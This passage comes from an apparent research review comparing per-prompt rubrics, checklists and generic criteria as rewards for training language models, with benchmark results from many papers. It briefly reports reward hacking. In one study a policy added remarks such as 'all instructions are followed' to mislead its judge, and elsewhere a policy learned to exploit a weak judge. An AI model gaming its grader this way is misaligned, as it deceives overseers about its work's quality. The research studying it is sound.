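The researchers and GPT-4o both preferred the candidate-based checklists overall, but they rated specific qualities differently. The researchers found the candidate-based checklists much more atomic, while GPT-4o rated nearly all items atomic under both methods and found the candidate-based checklists less comprehensive. The researchers preferred the candidate-based checklists for 28 instructions and the alternative for 19, with three ties, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's preference, 256 to 203, is harder to attribute to chance.

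Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each kind of checklist. On FollowBench, the share of answers that met every constraint was 71.4% before training, 72.8% with direct checklists and 75.3% with candidate-based ones. On IFEval, which tests constraints that code can check, the average score fell from 77.3 to 76.9 with direct checklists and rose to 78.6 with candidate-based ones. On InFoBench, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.3 with direct checklists and 84.1 with candidate-based ones.

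The paper offers two possible explanations for why candidate-based checklists worked better. They may be more detailed and objective, or the policy may have had little left to learn from a checklist that restates the instruction, since it had already learned to follow instructions. The method's weakness is that it depends on the sampled answers. Small models fail in obvious ways, so a list of their failures may miss the subtler mistakes of a stronger policy.

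### A preferred and a rejected answer

Flawed answers alone don't show which flaws people mind. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, gives the generator a preferred and a rejected answer and asks for criteria that explain the preference. The resulting rubric contains hard rules, which are stated in the prompt, and principles, which describe qualities the prompt leaves implicit.

One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both answers follow the hard rule, which is to put the sentence in the negative. The principles, which explain the preference, are to preserve the meaning while negating it and to keep the sentence's structure and key components. Only the preferred answer follows them.

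The same model then judges the two answers using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the original preference. For prompts with more than two ranked answers, they keep the rubric only if the verdicts match the ranking on at least half of the pairs. The final dataset covers about 35,700 prompts.

This filter is lenient, because a judge guessing at random would agree with the label on a single pair half the time. A rubric's quality is also limited by the quality of the preferences it explains. For science and medical prompts, Liu and colleagues had two reward models rank the answers, so those rubrics may reproduce the reward models' biases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the data can survive the filter, especially on subjective or culturally sensitive criteria.

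### Rubrics for similar prompts

RubricRAG (Dhole and Agichtein, March 2026) gives the generator examples of rubrics that experts wrote for other prompts. For a new health question, it retrieves the 20 most similar HealthBench prompts from a training set, using an embedding model that represents each prompt as a list of numbers so that similar prompts lie close together. The generator reads these prompts and their physician-written rubrics before writing a rubric for the new question.

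Dhole and Agichtein tested the generated rubrics by having a judge score the physicians' answers to the 300 prompts twice, once with those rubrics and once with the physicians' rubrics. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. When the generator reasoned step by step, the correlation was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.50 with similar ones, a gain of only 0.03 over random ones. With similar examples and reasoning switched off, it was 0.55.

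For the user in labor, the examples corrected most of the sign errors, leaving only one of five negative weights attached to good behavior. The examples also produced redundancy, the method's typical fault. Two criteria award 10 points each for advising urgent transfer, and two more deduct 10 points each for failing to stress it or for delaying it, so an answer that neglects the transfer can miss both awards and incur both deductions for one mistake.

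RubricRAG also needs a stock of expert rubrics in the same field. Tkachenko and colleagues added expert rubrics for other tasks in the same benchmark to their own generator's instructions and saw no improvement. They suggest that tasks differ too much, even within one benchmark, for these examples to help, or that their detailed instructions already included anything useful in the examples.

### Training the generator

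Developers can train a model on example rubrics instead of showing it examples each time. Dhole and Agichtein trained one generator to reproduce physicians' rubrics. Its criteria were closer to the physicians' in wording than the untrained model's were, but a judge rated them less similar in meaning. Imitating an expert's rubrics evidently does not necessarily teach a generator to grade like the expert. A second generator was trained through GRPO, with a reward based mainly on similarity to the physicians' criteria. The scores from its rubrics had a correlation of 0.33 with the scores from physicians' rubrics, compared with 0.43 for the untrained model.

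Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the OpenRubrics data to write a rubric from the prompt alone, so it needs no answers after training. They trained a second copy to judge pairs of answers with the rubric. Together the two models averaged 70.1 on a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 57.7 when Qwen3-8B filled both roles without this training. Because both models had extra training, we can't tell from the gain how much better the rubrics were.

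Liu and colleagues then used the pair of models to choose preferred answers for DPO. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 79.5 on IFEval and 83.0 on InFoBench, compared with 78.6 and 84.1 after RLCF.

### Splitting broad criteria

Shen and colleagues try to remove generic and redundant criteria with Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). The generator reads eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts a rubric. If more than two answers meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad and has the generator split it into narrower ones. On the bicarbonate question, "explains the treatment safely" might become "recommends a partial dose first" and "explains the danger of overcorrection".

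One filter then removes criteria that favor answers from the weaker Llama 3 8B over those from GPT-4o, and another removes criteria that overlap with others. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Shen and colleagues justify this with an upper bound on the judge's error. In the simplest case, a rubric has m equally weighted criteria. Each one favors the better answer by an average margin μ, with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. The probability of preferring the wrong answer is then at most

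exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Noise cancels well across independent criteria (ρ = 0), as Bhattarai and colleagues also argue, but much less across correlated ones. If ρ is 0.5, 20 criteria reduce noise only as much as 1.9 independent ones would. Splitting a criterion therefore helps only when its parts measure different things.

For the same reason, RRD gives less weight to criteria that tend to pass or fail together. It sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)·**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a vector of ones. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third is independent of both, and all three have the same variance, each of the first two gets about 75% of the third's weight. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy with RRD rubrics was 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with these weights.

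RRD's rubrics also worked better in training than ordinary generated rubrics. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9 on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities. It scored 79.2 after training with ordinary generated rubrics and 82.8 after training with RRD's.

Shen and colleagues warn that splitting criteria too finely may produce ones that describe accidental features of the sample answers, such as their style, instead of lasting differences in quality. The choice of samples also affects accuracy, which fell from 73.3% to 60.3% on JudgeBench when the team replaced Gemini's answers with those of a small Llama model. RLCF uses weak answers to find ways an answer can fail, but RRD needs strong ones, because a criterion that several strong answers meet is probably too easy.

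### Rubricon

Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI published in October 2026, combines several of these ideas without training the generator. In their experiments, GPT-5.1 answers the prompt five times and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B answers it three times. GPT-5.1 then writes the rubric, and GPT-5 mini judges each answer against each criterion three times.

Rubricon relies on the gap between the two models' pass rates, called the strong–weak edge. If GPT-5.1's answers pass a criterion in 12 of 15 verdicts and Llama's pass in 3 of 9, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics independently, using the prompt, its own sample answers and any reference material. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge. Four steps then add criteria to it:

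1. **Gap fill** takes criteria from the other four drafts if they cover something new.
2. **Prompt coverage** breaks the prompt into separate requirements and adds those that the rubric misses.
3. **Negative probing** has GPT-5.1 write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might not catch. A reviewer model that sees only the prompt and the answer lists the defects, and another call turns any new ones into criteria.
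4. **Completeness probing** has GPT-5.1 write an answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer lists what is still missing, and these omissions become criteria too.

Pruning then removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a model flags as easy for a weak or evasive answer to satisfy. Adding and pruning can be repeated, and the main results come from two rounds.

To evaluate the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues collected answers from eight other models, several of them newer than GPT-5.1. For each task, they ranked the eight answers by the generated rubric and by an expert's rubric, then compared the two rankings. The table shows the average rank correlation across four benchmarks of professional, consumer and health tasks. These figures are not comparable with Dhole and Agichtein's, which compare scores across prompts.

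| Stage | Criteria per rubric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five drafts | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |
| After a second round | 32.3 | 0.428 |

Nearly all of the first round's gain came from the two probing steps and pruning. Selecting the best draft added 0.005, and the next two steps added nothing on average. Merging all five drafts, duplicates included, gave 0.402 but left the judge with 103 criteria to check.

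RRD reached 0.393 with the same generator, and a coding agent free to choose its own procedure reached 0.318. The OpenRubrics generator averaged 0.167, but it is a much smaller model and saw only the prompt, so this result is weak evidence about the value of training a generator. Rubricon scored higher than RRD on all four benchmarks. The gap was largest on consumer tasks (0.385 against 0.316), though there were only 80 of them.

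Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with RRD's. On 500 other prompts, scored with physicians' criteria, the Rubricon policy got 0.739 and the RRD policy got 0.708, a difference of 0.031 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043). The difference stayed about the same when two other judges scored the answers. The experiment does not show how much Rubricon's refinement adds to a first draft, because no policy was trained on unrefined drafts. Both generators also saw example answers written by physicians, so the rubrics relied on some human input.

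### Is the stronger model's answer better?

RRD and Rubricon both treat the stronger model's answers as better. Tkachenko and colleagues concede that this isn't guaranteed for every prompt, but think the reverse is unlikely if developers choose the two models well. A bigger problem is that the stronger model's answer can be better overall but worse in one respect. A criterion that correctly identified this weakness would have a negative edge, so pruning could remove that criterion.

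Shen and colleagues say people may prefer the weaker model's behavior when it comes to caution, brevity, calibrated uncertainty and some refusals. They recommend turning off their filter in these areas or comparing several strong models.

In one of Rubricon's published examples, a user writes that a friend who ate peanuts has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. Rubricon added a criterion against stating with certainty that the friend has anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named anaphylaxis outright and failed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it "could be" anaphylaxis and passed. The physicians' rubric had no criterion about certainty and ranked Claude's answer higher. Pruning removed the certainty criterion for its negative edge and six others for being too easy, and the correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.42 to 0.93.

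Removing the criterion made sense in an emergency, where hedging could cause delay. For an ambiguous symptom, a criterion that warns against false certainty might be worth keeping. But if GPT-5.1 tended to sound more certain than Llama, Llama's advantage on that criterion would still count against keeping it.

The edge is also calculated from only a few answers. If one of GPT-5.1's five answers and one of Llama's three meet a demanding criterion, the criterion's edge is 0.20 − 0.33, or −0.13, and pruning removes it. But to stay useful as models improve, a rubric needs criteria that even strong models usually miss.

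Rubricon's results may depend less on this assumption than its design suggests. Selecting a draft by its edge barely helped. Pruning helped more, but it also removes criteria that are too easy, and these made up nine of the eleven removals in the two published examples. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the finished rubrics.

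## Do per-prompt criteria train better models than fixed ones?

Models trained with per-prompt criteria follow detailed instructions better than models trained with fixed criteria. Published comparisons on health questions conflict. Most of the experiments also changed something besides the criteria, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Checklists against reward models and fixed qualities

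In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They kept the prompts the same and varied the method of choosing the better answer in each pair. RLCF used checklists and a 72-billion-parameter judge. Two alternatives used existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In a third, the same judge rated each answer on the four fixed qualities from UltraFeedback. In the fourth, the judge had nearly the same instructions as in RLCF but no checklist.

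The models were tested on five benchmarks. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows specific constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval contain general requests and score a model by how often a judge prefers its answer to one from GPT-4.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
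| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists (RLCF) | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only RLCF improved the model on all five benchmarks. It finished about 4 points ahead of the fixed qualities on IFEval and InFoBench. The gap on FollowBench is unclear because the published average for the fixed qualities is 72.6, but their scores for the benchmark's five difficulty levels average 70.1. Three of those five scores are also identical to the scores for the judge without a checklist, so one of the two rows probably contains a copying error.

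On general requests, the advantage over fixed qualities mostly disappears once the scores control for style or length. With style controlled, RLCF scored 48.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 47.9 for training on fixed qualities. With length controlled, RLCF scored lower on AlpacaEval, 37.1 to 38.7. The scoring also put the fixed qualities at a disadvantage, because the judge rated them on a coarse scale of 1 to 5, while each checklist score was an average of 25 ratings, each out of 100.

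The larger model's knowledge alone does not explain the gains. Training with the same judge but no checklist made the policy worse on InFoBench. When Viswanathan and colleagues instead trained the policy to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers, its Arena-Hard score fell from 51.3 to 32.6.

Some results favor reward models. Skywork did much better than RLCF on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites the RLCF work as evidence that checklists consistently outperform reward models, but that claim is stronger than its results support.

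Checklist scores also agree less often with human judgments. RewardBench measures how often a scoring method picks the answer labeled as better in a pair.

| | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

The gap is widest on safety, probably because a checklist drawn from a harmful request lists what the request asks for, so an answer that complies can outscore a refusal. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is no substitute for safety training. For the other categories, they cite earlier findings that a reward model's accuracy on such pairs doesn't reliably predict how well it trains a policy. Skywork's results are consistent with this. It picked the better answer far more often than the checklists did, but training with it made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench.

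### One generic rubric for every prompt

The comparison with UltraFeedback's qualities changes both the criteria and the scoring scale. A more direct test gives the judge one generic rubric for every prompt and scores it in the same way as the per-prompt rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues included such a variant in Rubrics as Rewards. It has four criteria of equal weight:

- The answer is correct, with no errors that could mislead the user.
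- It covers all essential parts of the question in enough detail.
- It is concise.
- It meets the user's practical needs.

Gunjal and colleagues compared the variants with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best per-prompt variant, which used implicit aggregation, beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. These are relative gains. In an earlier version of the experiment, which they describe on their company's website, a 28% gain on 1,000 HealthBench prompts was a rise from 24.9% to 31.9%.

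The generic rubric did worse than the per-prompt ones. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that effective training requires per-prompt rubrics, because generic criteria miss a particular question's requirements and the common mistakes in answering it.

But the per-prompt rubrics also gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, more information. For the bicarbonate question, it could look for 150 mEq, the figure from the reference answer. With the generic rubric, it had to determine on its own whether a dose was correct. Some of the per-prompt rubrics' advantage could therefore come from the answers they contain, which a judge could also get by seeing the reference answer directly.

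Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench. They trained policies on about 3,500 of its prompts and evaluated them on 1,000 others.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Per-prompt rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Per-prompt rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

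Showing the judge a reference answer produced nearly two thirds of the total gain, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly beat the reference-answer judge, but the difference was 0.3 points.

The third row is better evidence for precision, because those rubrics contain no reference answer and still raised the score by 8 points. The rubric generator, o3-mini, was a capable model and might have supplied medical knowledge that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, lacked. But in a related experiment, rubrics from a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters led to a score of 31.9%. A model that small probably added little to GPT-4o-mini's medical knowledge, so most of the gain over a plain rating seems to come from spelling out what to check. The table has no row for the generic rubric, so it doesn't show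 how much of this gain requires a separate rubric for each prompt.

### A test that favored the generic rubric on health

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on a larger and more varied set of questions. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn web documents into about 100,000 questions across ten fields. Gemini also wrote a reference answer and a rubric for each question, with an average of 11 criteria per rubric. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the same questions, comparing four rewards. Qwen3-32B judged responses against the per-question rubrics. The generic rubric had criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

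| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Generic rubric | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| Per-question rubrics | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

Per-question rubrics had the best average, but they led the generic rubric by only 0.9 points. Without IFEval, the generic rubric would lead by about half a point. On HealthBench, the per-question rubrics came last, behind even the judge with no criteria.

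Li and colleagues think that scoring broad qualities is enough for some tests, and that per-question rubrics help most where requirements vary a lot between prompts. IFEval is the clearest case, since one prompt may limit the length and another may require certain keywords or a particular language. A judge scoring a generic criterion such as clarity has no instruction to check any of these. The reference-answer judge has a similar weakness, because an answer can closely match the reference's content and still break the prompt's formatting rules. This may be why that reward did best on HealthBench and collapsed on IFEval.

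The HealthBench result contradicts that of Gunjal and colleagues, and neither paper establishes why. Part of the difference may come from the judges, since Qwen3-32B may be better than GPT-4o-mini at applying a broad criterion like accuracy to a medical answer. The content of the rubrics could also matter. One published rubric, about the herpes virus HSV-1, deducts 10 points from an answer that omits the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine, a detail that comes from the source document. A policy trained on thousands of such rubrics may learn to supply such details, while HealthBench also gives credit for things like telling a user when to seek urgent care.

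A third comparison strongly favored per-prompt criteria. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to review scientific papers. Given a paper and a type of weakness, the model states what is wrong and then suggests a revision. The scores below are GPT-5.4's overall ratings of each part.

| Training | Statement of the weakness | Suggested revision |
|---|---|---|
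| Supervised training only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Then GRPO with a fixed rubric | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Then GRPO with a judge's overall rating | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Then GRPO with a rubric for each weakness | 69.3 | 73.4 |

All the prompts here belong to one task, which should suit a fixed rubric, yet the fixed rubric barely changed the model. Ma and colleagues argue that generic criteria cannot specify which evidence or experiment matters for a particular paper, or where in it a revision belongs. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the per-prompt rubrics, applied most of their criteria during training and then rated the results. Any bias it has toward certain kinds of review would favor the model trained on its rubrics. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-5.4 when they compared the finished model with other systems, but they did not compare the four kinds of training.

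A fixed rubric did worse than an overall rating in this experiment but better in ARES, so results for one generic rubric are weak evidence about fixed criteria in general. The four short sentences that Gunjal and colleagues used are a weak baseline, and a fixed rubric that experts had developed for a single field might do considerably better.

### Why precision should help

With a per-prompt rubric, the judge doesn't have to infer what the prompt requires each time it grades an answer. If this explains the gains, they should be largest for prompts with many requirements and for weaker judges.

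The first prediction mostly holds for RLCF. FollowBench adds one constraint at each of its five levels. After checklist training, the share of answers that met every constraint rose by 1.2, 4.6, 3.5, 2.9 and 7.4 points at levels one to five. The gain was smallest at the first level and largest at the fifth, but it shrank between the second and the fourth.

Viswanathan and colleagues also broke down the FollowBench results by type of constraint. Content constraints limit what an answer may cover. One example is a question about how recent economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision, with the added requirement that the answer consider inflation in the same period.

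| | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Checklists, programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| Checklists, judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Checklists, both (RLCF) | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

RLCF improved the model most on content, where training with Skywork made it worse. Viswanathan and colleagues infer that checklists encourage a model to attend to the full instruction, while other rewards may teach it to attend to only part.

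The results for the separate components make this explanation less convincing. The content score fell by 4.8 points with the judge alone and by 0.8 with programs alone, and rose only when the two were combined. Yet the judge should account for most of the improvement, because programs can check few content constraints. Either each compensates for the other's errors on content, or much of the difference is noise. The breakdown also omits the policy trained on fixed qualities, so it cannot show whether fixed criteria would have produced the same pattern.

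To test the second prediction, Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of different sizes 3,027 pairs of answers to health questions. Each pair contained an answer approved by clinicians and a version that OpenAI's o3 model had deliberately made worse, for instance by removing safety warnings. Rubrics helped judges of every size to pick the better answer, and smaller judges gained most. The researchers then used four judges to train policies, with these results on medical questions:

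| Judge | With per-prompt rubrics | Without a rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained the most here too, but the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing. Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics make results more consistent across judges. The scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, a small difference for four policies. Both experiments compare a per-prompt rubric with no rubric, so they don't show whether a generic rubric would help small judges as much.

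### The requirement that RLCF adds to every checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues added their one fixed requirement, for a direct and suitable answer, because training on checklists in early experiments sometimes led the model to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

A checklist written for one prompt covers what distinguishes that prompt from others and tends to leave out what people expect of any answer. For example, a user who asks for a cover letter doesn't specify that they want the letter itself rather than a description of one, so the checklist may omit that requirement. The judge may then pass a description on every item because it mentions each point.

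He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem at Meta in *AdvancedIF*. Their policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. They responded by adding two fixed criteria to every rubric. One requires a response without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence. When they removed these criteria, the behavior came back.

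RLCF combines per-prompt criteria with a universal requirement, and Viswanathan and colleagues did not publish a comparison with and without that requirement. RLCF's benchmark results are therefore weak evidence for dropping fixed criteria altogether.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a mixture in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. GPT-5 wrote a rubric from each prompt alone, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model graded answers against it. The Qwen model also gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric. For the third part of the reward, programs checked exact constraints such as length. Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model several times, changing only the reward.

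| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The rubric clearly beat the overall score on writing but made no difference on IFEval. In ARES, by contrast, per-question rubrics beat an overall rating on IFEval by more than 20 points. The starting models may explain much of the difference between the two IFEval results, since the ARES policy had no earlier training in following instructions and so had far more to learn.

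Combining the rubric with the overall score added only about half a point to one point in training, but it helped more when Weng and colleagues used the rewards to rank existing answers. On RewardBench 2, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall score alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. The rubric alone was weak on safety (84.1, against 90.5 for the overall score), as RLCF's checklists had been. It also did worse on precise instruction-following (54.4 against 61.8), where per-prompt criteria should help most. Weng and colleagues suggest that a judge that checks criteria one at a time can miss how the parts of an answer work together.

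### Larger models

All the direct comparisons between generic and per-prompt rubrics used policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models but lacked the computing power to check.

Experiments on larger models show that training with per-prompt criteria works, but not that it beats fixed criteria, because Weng and colleagues compared different rewards only on the 7-billion-parameter model. When they applied their full reward to two larger models, the average over five benchmarks rose from 60.7 to 65.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 63.9 to 71.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

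He and colleagues used prompt-specific rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's largest open models. Its score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 on AdvancedIF, their own benchmark of complex instructions and long conversations, and from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, another test of long conversations. They did not train a version with a generic rubric for comparison.

Another limit of this evidence is its reliance on strong judges. RLCF's judge had ten times as many parameters as its policy, and ARES's had eight times as many. With such a large gap, a policy may improve partly by learning the judge's standards, and developers of the most capable models have no stronger judge to use. In the Meta experiment, He and colleagues came closer to that situation by using Llama 4 Maverick as both policy and judge. The untrained judge agreed poorly with human verdicts on individual criteria (an F1 score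 of 0.515, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the policy learned to exploit its weaknesses. Training the judge on human verdicts raised agreement to 0.728, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. Even with precise criteria, the experiment needed a good judge, and training that judge took a large amount of human labeling.

### Tests in the same format as the training

HealthBench, InFoBench and AdvancedIF grade answers against a list of criteria for each prompt. A policy trained on such lists may learn to cover many separate points, which would raise its score on these tests whether or not users found the answers better. *RubricHub (2026)* reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 69.3 on HealthBench after rubric training, higher than GPT-5. A model that small is unlikely to give better medical advice than GPT-5 in general, so the shared format of the training rubrics and the benchmark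 probably explains some of the result.

He et al. found that the scoring rule also matters. AdvancedIF counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. Their policy scored 58.1 when trained with the same rule and 53.6 when rewarded for the share of criteria it met. They think the stricter reward worked better partly because it matched the benchmark's rule. On IFEval, which uses programs to check answers, their policy's score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0, though the starting score left little room for improvement.

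Tests with other formats are therefore more informative. In both RLCF and ARES, per-prompt criteria led to higher IFEval scores than fixed ones, but IFEval's prompts resemble checklists because they contain explicit constraints. Exact-answer tests in mathematics and science don't resemble checklists. Gunjal and colleagues found gains on GPQA-Diamond, and Bhattarai and colleagues found that rubric training on scientific documents improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPQA-Diamond and on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Neither result isolates the benefit of per-prompt criteria over generic ones. ARES compares the two on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Per-question rubrics tied with the generic rubric on one test and scored 0.4 to 1.3 points higher on the other three.

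## How good are criteria written by models?

Rubrics that a language model writes from the prompt alone usually look sensible, but on difficult pairs of answers, a judge using them picks the better answer far less often than a judge using human-written rubrics. The difference has been much smaller when the rubrics are used in training.

### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers from three existing benchmarks, with each pair labelled to show which answer people preferred. The prompts cover chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety.

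Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways:

- The prompt combined several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for instance, has to avoid jargon.
- The worse answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.
- Model judges made at least two distinct reasoning errors when they compared the answers.

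Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria that both annotators agreed on. The annotators did not see the answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to a particular answer. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes/no items.

Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The three conditions were otherwise identical. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

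| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but it started well below chance. The five judges that started above 50% gained only 1.6 to 4.4 points. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points for all seven judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, which was right on 61.1% of the pairs without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. Rubricon, the pipeline by Tkachenko and colleagues that repeatedly adds and prunes criteria, reached 59.8%.

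To separate the quality of the rubrics from the skill of the judge, Zhang and colleagues had two people grade 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini was right 83% of the time with human rubrics and 54% with its own, so better graders could not make up for poor rubrics.

More computation didn't help much either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. Repeated refinement changed each model's accuracy by at most a point. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

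These scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary pairs. The reward model ArmoRM picked the better answer 77% to 97% of the time in three RewardBench categories, but only 50.3% of the time here. Choosing pairs on which model judges reason badly probably also widens the gap between model and human rubrics, because a model that misses a point when judging a pair is likely to miss it again when writing criteria.

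### Two plausible rubrics that reward the worse answer

One user in RubricBench asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB's format and wants it to "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires an answer to state this, specify which queries it supports and implement those. The model's rubric requires the code to handle all cases and to use a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

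The first answer converts some queries by matching text patterns but claims to handle them all. The second explains that full conversion isn't feasible and offers code for a subset. The second answer wins under the human rubric, but the first wins under the model's rubric because it has the expected components, while the second fails for being incomplete.

Another user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a figure. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the answer that asks for the rate fails because it contains no number. But a guessed rate could badly mislead the user even if the arithmetic is correct. If the user means a single deposit with yearly compounding, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%.

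In both cases, the model's criteria test how fully an answer does what the prompt literally asks, but not whether the prompt can be answered as it stands. The same weakness, which also affected RLCF's checklists, appears with safety prompts. When a prompt asked for graphic descriptions of a real celebrity's body, a model wrote criteria that required those details, so a refusal would fail. Across the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, accuracy on safety pairs was 25% to 39% with model-written rubrics and 89% to 95% with human-written ones.

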